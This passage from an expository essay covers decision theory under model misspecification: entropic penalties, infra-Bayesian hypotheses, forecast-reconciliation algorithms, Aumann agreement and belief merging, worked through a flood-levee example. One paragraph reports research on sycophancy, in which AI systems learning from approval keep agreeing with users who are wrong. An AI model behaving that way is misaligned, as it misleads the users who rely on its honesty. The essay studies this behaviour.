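If a council has only model A and sets λ at 5, raising the levee is worth −5 × ln(0.9 × e^(−2) + 0.1) = 7.53. Doing half of each is worth 6 at any λ, because it yields 6 whether the river is low or high.

| λ | Opponent's chance of a low river | Expected payoff of the levee at that chance | Penalty | Value of the levee | Choice |
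|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.90 | 9.00 | 0 | 9.00 | Levee |
| 10 | 0.77 | 7.68 | 0.73 | 8.41 | Levee |
| 5 | 0.55 | 5.49 | 2.04 | 7.53 | Levee |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 3.92 | 4.49 | Half of each |

The council switches to the compromise when λ falls below about 2.94. It does so without considering any rival model, because the levee depends heavily on model A being right and the compromise doesn't.

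The council might make this choice because it dislikes risk, not because it fears misspecification. With one model, the formula ranks acts exactly as expected utility would if the council trusted A and valued each payoff u at −exp(−u/λ), a risk-averse utility function. The two explanations differ when the odds are known. At λ = 5, a council that fears misspecification would value a lottery with a known 0.9 chance of paying 10 at its expected payoff of 9, but would value the levee at only 7.53.

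The protection also doesn't cover events that every structured model rules out, because the relative-entropy penalty is infinite for any p that gives some probability to an event to which q gives none. If no structured model allows for the river changing its course, the criterion excludes that possibility, however low λ is.

### How much to fear

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues explain what it means for one person to fear misspecification more than another, but their theory leaves the choice of λ to the decision-maker. One way to choose it, which Hansen and Sargent use in macroeconomics, is to check whether the available data could rule out the opponent's choice of p. Suppose the river was low in nine of the last ten years. At λ = 10, this record favours model A over the opponent's choice by less than two to one, so the council could reasonably worry about that alternative. The ratio rises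 to about 19 to one at λ = 5, and to about 27,000 to one at λ = 2.94, where the council would give up the levee. A council with this record should therefore raise the levee. With only one low year on record, the ratio at λ = 2.94 is about four to one, and the compromise is much easier to defend.

A λ that suits one decision may not suit another, because λ is in the same units as the payoffs. Halving every payoff has the same effect on the choice as doubling λ. At λ = 2, the council prefers half of each to the levee, by 6 to 4.49. If every payoff is halved and λ stays at 2, it prefers the levee, by 3.50 to 3. It may be sensible to worry less when less is at stake, but two departments that write their payoffs on different scales would need different values of λ to be equally cautious. Adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change the choice, whereas it can in the smooth model with a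 square root.

### A preference that can be silent and one that must choose

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give their decision-maker two preferences. Her mental preference ranks one act above another only if the first does at least as well starting from every structured model, after allowing for the fear that the model is wrong, so it can leave some pairs of acts unranked. At λ = 5, for example, the levee is worth 7.53 starting from A but 0.45 starting from B. Doing half of each is worth 6 starting from either model, so the mental preference ranks neither act above the other. The council still has to choose, so the decision-maker also has a behavioural preference, which ranks every pair of acts.

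Two axioms connect the mental preference to behaviour. Under consistency, behaviour follows the mental preference wherever that preference gives a ranking. Under caution, the decision-maker chooses a sure result over an uncertain act unless her mental preference ranks the uncertain act at least as high. The council follows each of these axioms only in part. Together with the paper's other axioms, they lead to the minimum over Q in the formula.

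The paper uses two preferences to separate two kinds of doubt. Not knowing which model is best makes the mental preference incomplete. Fear that all the models are wrong makes it violate the independence axiom, even when there is just one model and the preference ranks every pair of acts. The paper proves that if the mental preference obeyed even certainty-independence, Gilboa and Schmeidler's weaker condition, behaviour would be ordinary maxmin. The council violates this condition by changing its mind when its payoffs are halved.

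Caution is the most debatable of these axioms, since it makes the council judge each act by its worst structured model, however little weight that model deserves. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also consider rules without it, one of which keeps the weight p on model A and averages the fear-adjusted values. Under this rule, at λ = 5, the council would raise the levee if p was above about 0.78, compared with 0.625 for the plain Bayesian average. This seems a better rule for a council that has good grounds for its weights but doubts both models.

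### Learning when the truth is not on the list

When none of a Bayesian agent's models is true, its beliefs normally settle on the one nearest to the truth in relative entropy, but that model can still be a bad guide to action. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) gives the example of someone who can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong one loses 1, and staying out pays 0. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the person's only models put the chance of heads at 0.9 and 0.4. The second is closer to the truth, with a relative entropy of 0.08 against 0.31. As the tosses accumulate, the person becomes certain of the second model, keeps betting on tails and loses 0.2 per toss on average.

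In the coin and river examples, the agent sees the same evidence whatever it does. When actions affect the evidence, an agent's own actions can keep it from discovering that its model is false. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) describes a tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day because it believes that otherwise the sun would not rise. The sun always rises, as the tribe's model predicts, and the tribe never skips the ritual, which would prove the model wrong. The paper also describes a governor in colonial India whose model fails. He pays a bounty for dead cobras, but people start breeding them, some escape, and the cobra population grows. His model did not include breeding, so he has to abandon it.

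Another of their examples has no stable outcome. An agent repeatedly chooses between two acts, left and right, and sees only whether each attempt succeeds. It considers two causal models, but both acts actually succeed half the time.

| | Chance that right succeeds | Chance that left succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Model R | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Model L | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Truth | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An agent that favours model R chooses right, which then succeeds only half the time, as model L predicts. Each success multiplies the odds on R by 1.5 and each failure halves them, so a success and a failure together reduce the odds by a quarter. Eventually the agent switches to model L and chooses left, but left also succeeds only half the time, which is evidence for model R. Halpern and colleagues prove that the agent keeps switching for ever. Acting on either model produces evidence for the other, and the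 agent never discards either, because both allow successes and failures of either act. The switching does no harm here, since the two acts are equally good, but an agent with a third option that succeeded slightly more than half the time might overlook it for the same reason.

They also describe an agent that suspects its models are incomplete. For each act, it estimates the chance of seeing something none of its models can explain, and it assigns a value to such a discovery. The agent might then try an unfamiliar act out of curiosity, particularly when its familiar options are poor. This wouldn't help with left and right, where nothing the agent sees is strictly impossible under its models.

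In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI systems that learn from people's approval. Their main example is sycophancy, or agreeing with users even when they are wrong. The system assumes that people approve of agreement with probability θ and of honesty with probability 1 − θ, so it can't represent people who often approve of both. Suppose people approve of 60% of agreeable answers and 80% of honest ones. A system that always agrees sees 60% approval, concludes that honesty would get 40%, and keeps agreeing. A system that starts out honest stays honest. If the true rates are both below one half, the system switches back and forth. Honesty is the only lasting outcome if people approve of honest answers more than half the time and of agreeable ones less than half the time. A system with a correct model would be honest whenever honesty got more approval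 than agreement.

Xu and colleagues report the predicted patterns in behavioural experiments on six families of language models. The theory shows that increasing the reward for honesty may not be enough if a system's model can't represent the difference. The experiments are weaker evidence that language models hold a belief in this single-number form, since other ways of learning could produce the same behaviour.

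### Letting the fear depend on the fit

A fixed λ has an obvious drawback. A council that keeps it low stays cautious even if model A predicts the river perfectly for a century, and one that keeps it high stays confident even if A fails. Lanzani proposes that fear should depend on how well the models have explained the data. The agent updates the weights on its models by Bayes' rule and averages their fear-adjusted values. It also compares its best model with the best explanation in a much broader class of unstructured models. In the notation used here, it sets

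λ = c / (average shortfall per observation)

The shortfall is the difference between the log-probabilities that the two explanations assign to the record, and c is a positive constant. (Lanzani's parameter is the inverse of λ, so a higher value means more fear.) If the true model is on the list, the average shortfall approaches zero, λ grows without limit, and the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian. If it is not, the average shortfall approaches the true model's distance from the nearest model on the list.

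In the coin example, that distance is 0.08. With c = 0.1, λ settles at about 1.2 and a bet on tails is worth −0.19 to the agent, so it does not bet. Any c below 0.2 has the same effect.

The rule also helps the council when the river is low half the time, at random. A Bayesian council would keep swinging between A and B on such a river. Both models are at a distance of 0.51 from this river, so with c = 1, λ settles near 2. At that λ, even when the council is almost certain that A is the better model, the levee is worth only about 4.4 to it, and it does half of each. If the river had followed model A, the same council would have ended up raising the levee.

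Lanzani proves that such a rule can meet two standards at once. The agent's long-run average payoff is almost as good as the best result it could have guaranteed itself, even if all its models are wrong. And if its models are right or very nearly right, it does almost as well as someone who knows the truth. The proof assumes that the same model fits best whatever the agent does, and that acts which reveal the truth about one act's results also reveal it for the others. In some decision problems, a rule that reacts much more or much less strongly to the average shortfall fails one of the standards. If the reaction is too weak, an agent whose behaviour settles ends up acting on the nearest model as if it were true, while too strong a reaction leads to an extreme form of maxmin. The rule's weakness is that a suitable c depends on the problem, and the council would have to choose it before knowing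 how wrong its models are.

If an agent fears model error more when its models fit badly, it can also cycle between policies. Lanzani applies the theory to a central bank whose models explain the results of a cautious monetary policy well. The bank therefore becomes less afraid that its models are wrong and tries a more aggressive policy. Its models explain the results of that policy badly, so its fear returns and it goes back to the cautious one.

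### Infra-Bayesian hypotheses

Infra-Bayesianism uses deliberately incomplete hypotheses, unlike the methods so far, which start from complete models and allow for error around them. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel presented it in 2020, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, as a solution to the problem that an agent's hypotheses can't include a full description of the world. Each hypothesis describes only the part of the world that the agent can hope to predict, and the agent assumes the worst about the rest.

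Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give a precise version. A hypothesis M assigns to each act a closed, convex set M(a) of probability distributions over what the agent may observe. The act's value is its worst expected reward within that set:

value of act a under M = min over μ in M(a) of E_μ[reward]

The model M is true if the real distribution lies in M's set in every round. The distribution can change arbitrarily within the set between rounds, even in response to the agent's past actions. One of Appel and Kosoy's examples is a household robot that can predict how objects behave fairly precisely but can only put loose limits on what people will do.

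Suppose the council knows that a reservoir upstream fills in even-numbered years, when the river stays low with a probability of at least 0.9. It knows nothing about odd-numbered years, when another town controls the sluices. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave the probabilities of that town's decisions unspecified, whereas a Bayesian would have to invent them. In even years, raising the levee is worth at least 9. In odd years, the levee and the move could each be worth nothing, while half of each is worth 6. By raising the levee in even years and doing half of each in odd ones, the council guarantees an expected value of at least 15 every two years, even if the other town watches what it builds and tries to cause trouble.

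Within one hypothesis, this is maxmin, but the agent can also learn which of several hypotheses are true. An infra-Bayesian council can treat A and B as two hypotheses and find out which one fits, whereas the maxmin council kept them in one set. Suppose its list also includes a more specific hypothesis, that the river runs high in odd years with a probability of at least 0.8. If that is also true, moving the low quarter in odd years is worth at least 8, and the guarantee rises to 17. Appel and Kosoy measure an agent's regret against the guaranteed value of a true hypothesis, so an agent with low regret on every hypothesis will earn, on average, at least about as much as the best true guarantee on its list.

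An infra-Bayesian set either includes a probability distribution or excludes it, whereas the entropic penalty increases gradually. At λ = 5, the imaginary opponent sets the chance of a low river at 0.55, but the levee is still worth 7.53 because the penalty is added to its expected value. If the council instead adopted the hypothesis that the chance is at least 0.55, the levee would be worth only 5.5 and the council would do half of each.

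### An update that keeps to the plan

Infra-Bayesianism can also stop a maxmin agent from reversing its plan for Ellsberg's urn when it learns that the ball isn't yellow, by having the agent record what it would have won in the cases that the evidence has excluded. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes each entry in the agent's set as a probability distribution with a scale factor and an added constant, the offset. When the agent observes an event, it removes the excluded cases from the distribution and adds their expected payoff to the offset.

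The agent's original bet on "black or yellow" and the alternative, "red or yellow", both pay $100 if the ball is yellow. Once the agent knows that it isn't, the two extreme models of the urn give these values, before a final rescaling that doesn't affect the choice:

| The 60 unknown balls | Keep "black or yellow" | Switch to "red or yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| All black | $66.67 + $0 = $66.67 | $33.33 + $0 = $33.33 |
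| All yellow | $0 + $66.67 = $66.67 | $33.33 + $66.67 = $100 |
| Worst case | $66.67 | $33.33 |

The second number in each sum is the offset. The agent keeps its original bet, so it has no reason to pay to avoid the information, and it doesn't need to add a model it knows is false, as a rectangular set would require. However, its choice depends on what it would have won if the ball had been yellow, even though it knows the ball isn't. This will seem odd to someone who thinks only the remaining possibilities should matter, but it is easier to accept for an agent that wants the best overall policy. When the set has only one entry, the rule is the same as Bayes' rule.

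### Guarantees, tests and difficulties

The main results concern how quickly an infra-Bayesian agent can learn. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among acts, each with a fixed but unknown set of possible distributions. For certain natural classes of hypotheses, it gives an algorithm with a proven upper bound on regret. Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to a much wider range of problems, including ones where each round is an episode of many steps. For episodes with a limited number of states and acts, they prove that regret can be kept to growth of about √T, where T is the number of episodes. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). For a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. Regret per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, even though no hypothesis describes the world completely.

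These guarantees still need at least one hypothesis on the list to be true, and a true hypothesis can be useless. "Anything may happen" is always true, but under it the council can guarantee only 6, by doing half of each. A narrower hypothesis supports a stronger guarantee but is more likely to be false. The theory makes realizability much easier to satisfy, but someone still has to find hypotheses that are both true and informative.

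Another obstacle is that Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient. They leave open whether an efficient one could achieve regret proportional to the square root of T in the episodic case. Their upper and lower bounds on regret also don't match, although together they determine which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn at this kind of rate. Kosoy and Pathak's 2026 work on robust bandits examines which cases are computationally manageable.

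Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for small problems in which the state doesn't change. In one test, the agent chooses repeatedly between two arms of a slot machine. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7, and the agent has to learn which is which. The world may be safe or risky, and in a risky world the better arm also occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities for which arm is better but does not assign a probability to whether the world is risky. The researchers compared it with Bayesian agents that always choose the arm with the highest expected reward.

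| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that assumes 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that assumes 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian that assumes 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to about 100 times as much regret. Its advantage therefore depends on how likely the designer is to get the prior badly wrong and how much worse a catastrophe is than years of small losses.

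The agent also ignores patterns in anything its hypotheses don't specify. In another test, one arm's chance of paying lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other's between 0.4 and 0.8, and both can change in every round. The agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of a payout, even if the first keeps paying more. This is right if an opponent controls the machine and is waiting for the agent to switch, but it needlessly loses reward if there is no opponent. The agent could learn that the first arm is reliably better only if the designer had thought to include that hypothesis.

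Aryal and colleagues also tested an agent in an environment that responds to its policy. A predictor puts $10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to also take a second box containing $1. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking one box earns $9 on average and taking both earns $2. The agent took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy. But the researchers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. They are now working on multi-step problems, where an early choice affects the agent's later options.

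## Bringing rival models into agreement

A council can use cautious decision rules to act while its models still contradict each other, but it can also try to change the models until they agree. An agent can reconcile its fragments by reasoning alone only where logic settles the question. The council can correct two models almost mechanically if they forecast the same events and it has a record of what happened. If the models share no variables, the council first needs a way to translate between them.

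### Finding where a constraint fails

The commenter who told Ngo that most worldviews are local also suggested that an agent identify the few constraints on how the world works that make up each worldview. If two constraints clash, at least one of them must fail to generalise to the case at hand, and the agent should try to work out which. The commenter accepts that people have little time and attention but doesn't think this forces them to use worldviews without examining them. A worldview's main constraint is often simple, and knowing it can be more useful than having a list of predictions.

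Suppose model A rests on the rule that the river stays low after a winter with little snow, and model B on the rule that a riverbed full of silt makes the river run high even at modest flows. Both rules fit the records. They conflict only now, because little snow has fallen and silt has raised the bed higher than ever. The council can check whether any of the low-snow winters on record came after the bed had risen. If none did, the snow rule is untested in current conditions, and a survey of the channel would help more than further argument about how much weight to give model A.

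Ngo accepts that this works for models from particular academic disciplines, but it is harder for the broad worldviews he has in mind. The commenter's example from AI safety debates shows the difficulty. One researcher thinks two conditions for an easy solution can't both hold, and another thinks a method that solves most problems will solve this one too. Both claims seem to hold widely, but mostly on different subjects, so they are hard to test against each other. Ngo points out that an agent that adds both to one worldview soon reaches a contradiction it may not know how to resolve, so he would combine policies instead.

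Neither of them wants to force the rules to be consistent. The commenter argues that dropping one rule to restore consistency would throw away information, and that an agent which can't tell which rule fails should admit it. People are used to living with such contradictions. They ask which rule they trust more in the situation, look for a plan that satisfies both, or check each rule for loopholes. Ngo thinks his policy approach leads to much the same advice, and in *Meta-rationality and frames* he gives much higher priority to consistency within each of the mind's frames than to consistency between them. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about where to spend effort. The commenter's advice is best when looking inside the models reveals something the agent can measure, as with the riverbed.

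### Correcting models where they disagree

Nobody can observe the probability that a particular patient will fall ill, because the patient either does or doesn't. Two models can therefore be equally accurate overall and still give many individuals very different forecasts. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, use such disagreements to improve the models. Their algorithm, Reconcile, works like this:

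1. Collect the cases in which the two forecasts differ by more than a tolerance ε. Separate those where the first model's forecast is higher from those where it is lower.
2. In each group, compare each model's average forecast with how often the event happened.
3. For each model and group, multiply the group's share of all cases by the square of the gap between forecast and outcome. Choose the pair with the largest result, and shift that model's forecasts in that group by the gap.
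4. Repeat until the models differ by more than ε in less than a share α of cases.

Within a group, one model's forecasts are always higher than the other's by more than ε. The two models' average forecasts therefore can't both match the average outcome, so the data must be evidence against at least one model.

Suppose one model gives a group of cases a probability of 0.8, another gives them 0.3, and the event happens in half of them. Roth and colleagues measure accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The first model is off by 0.3, so the algorithm moves its forecast to 0.5. This lowers its Brier score in the group from 0.34 to 0.25, a fall of 0.3² = 0.09. The models still differ by 0.2, so the next round moves the second model's forecast to 0.5. Its score falls from 0.29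 to 0.25, a fall of 0.2² = 0.04. If the group makes up a fifth of all cases, the two models' overall scores improve by 0.018 and 0.008.

The algorithm can't continue for ever, because every correction reduces an error that can't fall below zero. If B₁ and B₂ are the models' starting Brier scores, the number of rounds is at most

16 × (B₁ + B₂) / (αε²)

While the models still disagree in a share α of cases, one of the two groups contains at least α/2 of all cases. In that group, at least one model's average is wrong by ε/2 or more. Correcting it reduces that model's error by at least (α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8, though rounding the correction may lose up to half of this. If two models each start with an error of 0.2, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the algorithm takes at most 12,800 rounds.

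The council's models disagree every year, and A always gives a low river the higher probability. In the century with 54 low years, B's 0.1 is off by 0.44 and A's 0.9 by 0.36. Reconcile would move B to about 0.54 and then move A there too, so the council would do half of each. Bayesian model averaging gave A almost all the weight on the same record. Stacking also arrived at 0.54, but it could only have given a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, while Reconcile can move a model to any probability. Roth and colleagues think this freedom explains why equally accurate models need not go on disagreeing. Persistent disagreement arises when people insist that the final model belong to a fixed class, such as decision trees of limited depth.

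### What the corrections leave out

Reconcile guarantees agreement, but the models may agree on something false. Suppose it rains on half of all days, with no visible pattern. Roth and colleagues point out that no record of rainfall could show whether each day had an even chance of rain or whether God had chosen the rainy days in advance. If two models both predict 0.5, Reconcile has nothing to correct, though a forecaster with better information might still predict more accurately.

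The corrected models can also still disagree about some people. Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, who is among the 1% still in dispute, and suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts or using whichever forecast is more favorable to the person. This is practical because the cases are rare, but they may not be rare within every group. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the theorem allows the models' average forecasts for a group that makes up a tenth of the population to differ by as much as 0.05/0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6.

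The algorithm needs data that nobody used to build either model, and the number of cases required grows roughly as 1/(α³ε²). For the same ε and α this is 800,000, before constants and logarithmic factors, while estimating a single average in a group that makes up a fraction α of cases takes about 2,000. Roth and colleagues consider the requirement remarkably small because it doesn't grow with the complexity of the models, but it is still far more data than most people have for the decisions where their worldviews clash. The council's problem is unusually easy because its models disagree in the same way every year, so it only has to estimate one average. A century of records gives that average with a typical error of about five percentage points.

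In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the algorithm on five common datasets, on subjects such as crime and credit. It converged quickly and left the models with almost identical predictions. They also found that reconciling many models one after another preserves one model's accuracy for a large enough minority group, even if the other models are poor for that group. A plain average can lose that accuracy because the poor models can outweigh the good one.

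An error that every model shares causes no disagreement, so Reconcile can't detect it. If both river models underestimated the number of high years after a warm spring by the same amount, the council would see two matching forecasts. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, add a step for this problem. For each new case, they look at similar cases with known outcomes. If most of a model's errors on those cases go in the same direction, they shift its forecast to compensate, but only if this doesn't increase the error on those cases. The combined method reduced disagreement in their experiments while keeping accuracy competitive. It still relies on someone having recorded the features that make cases similar, such as spring temperature.

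### When better forecasts lead to worse decisions

People usually want models to agree so that they can decide what to do, but better forecasts don't always produce better decisions. Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, prove this with an example in which a hospital treats anyone whose chance of illness is above one half. In an illustrative version, there are two equally large groups of patients, and everyone in the first is healthy while everyone in the second is ill.

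| | Forecast for the healthy group | Forecast for the ill group | Squared error | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.40 | Half |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 | All |
| Model 1 after Reconcile | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 | All |

Model 1's forecasts of illness average 30%, but half of the patients are ill, so Reconcile raises both of the model's forecasts by 20 percentage points. Model 1's squared error falls, and the models now agree exactly. But the hospital, which used to treat nobody and was right not to treat the healthy group, now treats only that group.

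Models can also agree closely and still lead to different acts. The council should raise the levee when the chance of a low river is above 0.6, so a forecast of 0.61 favours the levee and one of 0.59 favours half of each. This kind of disagreement is usually harmless. Here, the two acts differ in value by only 0.1 under either forecast. The hospital's problem is more serious because both forecasts were badly wrong about which patients were ill.

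Du and colleagues propose an algorithm, ReDCal, that looks for cases where the models recommend different acts and at least one model implies that the choice matters. It finds the model whose estimate of the difference between the two acts is further from the data, and corrects that model's average forecast. It then adjusts that model further until the model's forecasts are right on average among the disputed cases where the model recommends a given act. Du and colleagues prove that the models end up recommending the same acts in almost all cases, and that losses from decisions rise by no more than a limit the user can make very small. On photographs of everyday objects and of skin lesions, ReDCal reduced those losses more than Reconcile did but improved the Brier score less. An agent that knows which decisions it will face should therefore reconcile its models with those decisions in mind.

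### Aumann's theorem

Reconcile is for people who share data but may begin with different beliefs. The economist Robert Aumann studied the reverse case. He proved in 1976 that if two Bayesians have the same prior but see different data, and their current credences in an event are common knowledge, those credences must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. The result doesn't require them to show each other their evidence.

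Later work showed that people can reach this point by taking turns to announce their credences. Suppose one of a levee's nine numbered sections is leaking, and each is equally likely to be the one. Two inspectors want to know whether the leak is beside the school, in section 3 or 4. The first inspector's instruments can only narrow the leak to sections 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. The second's can only narrow it to sections 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Each inspector knows how the other's instruments work. The leak is in section 1.

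The first inspector knows the leak is in sections 1–3 and announces a credence of 1/3. The second knows it is in sections 1–4 and announces 1/2. The first learns nothing useful from this and repeats 1/3. The repetition lets the second rule out section 4. If the leak were there, the first would have known it was in sections 4–6, narrowed it down to section 4 after hearing 1/2, and announced 1. The second therefore also moves to 1/3.

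People can agree without having combined what they know. Suppose two gatekeepers each know whether their own gate is open, and each thinks the other's is equally likely to be open or shut. Both have a credence of 0.5 that the gates are in the same position. They agree at once, so they have no reason to keep talking, although they could settle the question by telling each other whether their own gates are open.

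Aumann's theorem relies on a common prior, which is a strong assumption. If the levee office and the housing office have seen the same evidence and still put the chance of a low river at 0.9 and 0.1, they must have started from different priors, so the theorem doesn't apply. Announcing these numbers gives neither office new information about the river, and each can reasonably keep its own view even when it knows exactly what the other believes.

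### Agreement without a common prior

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace the common prior with a condition on track records. Their example is a doctor and a predictive model. The model has learned from many more patients, but the doctor notices things that are hard to enter into a computer, such as how a patient reacts to touch. The two take turns giving forecasts and learn the outcome after each conversation.

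Their condition, conversation calibration, requires each party's forecasts to be right on average, given the forecast the other has just made. For example, when the doctor predicts 0.4 and the model responds with 0.7, the event should happen 70% of the time. A Bayesian with a correct prior would meet this condition, but a full prior isn't necessary. Collina and colleagues show how to convert any predictive model into one that approximately meets it.

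The condition leads to agreement by the same arithmetic as Reconcile. On the occasions when the model replies 0.7 to the doctor's 0.4, its forecast has a squared error lower by 0.3² = 0.09. A reply that differs by more than ε therefore reduces the error by more than ε² on average. If such disagreement lasted for K rounds on a share δ of days, the average error would fall by at least K × δ × ε². Since the error starts at no more than 1, K can be at most about

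1 / (ε²δ)

With ε and δ both at 0.1, the doctor's and the model's probabilities come within 0.1 of each other on 90% of days, after at most 1,000 rounds. That is too many for any doctor, but it is only an upper limit. If each party names the act it would choose, instead of a probability, the limit falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds. They then stop once each rates the other's act nearly as good as its own. Longer conversations also bring larger guaranteed improvements in accuracy.

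For people who make the same kind of forecast every day, this is a more realistic route to agreement than a common prior. It helps the council less, because the council learns only one outcome a year. Neither of the council's models is calibrated on a river that is low about half the time, so both would need correcting before the guarantee applied.

*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) looks for ways to make separately trained models approximately agree from the start. Even two models trained on the same data can disagree if their training involves chance, and replacing one with the other can then disrupt software that relies on the original's predictions.

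### Translating between different variables

All these methods need models that forecast the same events. The snowmelt and silt models forecast different events, so the council needs a translation between their ontologies, the things and variables each model uses.

Topos Institute's *The Sun is Good* (2025) describes a couple, Alice and Bob, who argue about sunscreen. They cite medical evidence, but much of the disagreement comes from models neither has stated. Alice thinks that if Bob cared about her, he would listen without quibbling over statistics. Bob dislikes feeling forced into things and, deeper down, believes the sun is good. The essay recommends that people write such models down. If a city makes everyone use one modelling language, it will exclude those who can't express themselves in it. The institute is therefore building software, CatColab, in which people can build different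 modelling languages and describe translations between them. AI would suggest changes to a model, and people would choose among them.

The essay offers this as a vision and reports no tests of whether it helps people agree. It also rejects the idea that models approximate a world that anyone can check them against, although it accepts that observations can count against a model. Reconcile depends on such observations, so it can't help Alice and Bob decide whether the sun is good. Writing the models down would at least show them which parts of their argument a study of skin cancer could settle.

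John Wentworth and David Lorell proved a more precise result about translation in *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies* (2025). They consider two agents whose models make the same predictions about what they can observe but explain the observations with different hidden variables, or latents. A latent is natural if separate parts of the observations carry no further information about each other once its value is known, and if either part alone is enough to work out that value. If one agent's latent is natural, the other agent can compute it from any latent in its own model that makes the parts uninformative about each other in this way. The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

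Suppose the river has a fixed but unknown chance of staying low each year, and the council has records for 1,000 even-numbered years and 1,000 odd-numbered years. Once the council knows the chance, the even years can't help it predict the odd ones. The council can also estimate the chance from either half of the record alone, with a typical error of 1.6 percentage points. The chance is therefore approximately natural, and another model that explains what the two halves have in common must contain roughly the same information, even if its variables have different names. The river's depth on one afternoon isn't natural in this sense, and another model may have no counterpart for it.

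The theorem assumes that the agents already make the same predictions, but the users of A and B don't. It would help the council only after something like Reconcile had removed their disagreement about the river itself.

### Goals whose variables disappear

An agent that adopts a better model may find that its goals refer to things the new model doesn't contain. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He proposed looking for a probabilistic mapping between the states of the old and new models that makes the models behave as similarly as possible. The agent then values each new state by the average value of the old states it corresponds to.

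Suppose the council replaces "low" and "high" with a measurement of how much water the channel can hold. If a certain capacity corresponds to a low river with probability 0.7 and a high one with probability 0.3, raising the levee in that state is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. This is a sensible way to carry over the old payoffs, but it works less well if the new model includes a state that the old one lacked, in which the river leaves its bed and flows round the town. A mapping would still assign this state some mixture of "low" and "high", and so give it a value, but the number would have little to do with why the council cared about floods. The council would do better to ask what it wanted from a low river, such as dry houses, and check whether the new model can describe that.

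### Merging statements that contradict each other

Sometimes an agent has only statements, without probabilities or a record of outcomes. Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez developed a theory for this case in *Merging Information Under Constraints* (2002). It describes how to combine several sets of beliefs into one that satisfies a given constraint.

Suppose the council is certain that if the riverbed has risen and the upstream sluices are open, the river will run high. It receives three reports:

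- The surveyor reports that the bed has risen and the sluices are open.
- The sluice keeper reports that the sluices are open and the river will stay low.
- The gauge reader reports that the bed has risen and the river will stay low.

Each report is possible by itself, but combining any two breaks the constraint. Voting on the claims one at a time doesn't help. Each claim has two supporters out of three, so all three would pass, and the constraint rules out that combination.

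One standard method counts, for each possible situation, how many claims in the reports would have to change to match it. It then keeps the situations with the smallest total.

| Situation | Surveyor | Sluice keeper | Gauge reader | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed risen, sluices open, river high | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bed risen, sluices shut, river low | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Bed not risen, sluices open, river low | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
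| Bed not risen, sluices shut, river low | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The other three situations that the constraint allows have totals of 4 or 6. The merged belief is therefore that exactly one of the three claims is false, without specifying which. The commenter on Ngo's post recommended holding this belief, and here it follows from a general rule.

Konieczny and Pino Pérez judge merging methods by a list of postulates. The main ones are:

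- The result satisfies the constraint, and it is consistent whenever the constraint is.
- If the sources are consistent with each other and with the constraint, the result simply combines everything they report.
- Only the content of the reports matters, so rewording one changes nothing.
- When merging two sources that each respect the constraint, the result can't be compatible with one and incompatible with the other.
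- If two groups of sources have compatible results when merged separately, merging all the sources together gives the combination of those results.

These postulates allow methods that treat minorities differently. Suppose two sources report that the bed has risen, the sluices are open and the river will run high, and a third denies all three claims. Minimising the total distance gives the majority's report, at distances of 0, 0 and 3 from the sources. Another method that satisfies the postulates first minimises the distance to the source furthest from the result. Under this method, the river will run high and exactly one of the other two claims is true, at distances of 1, 1 and 2. This seems fair when the sources are people with competing interests, but it is an odd way to find out about a river, because none of the sources reported that conclusion.

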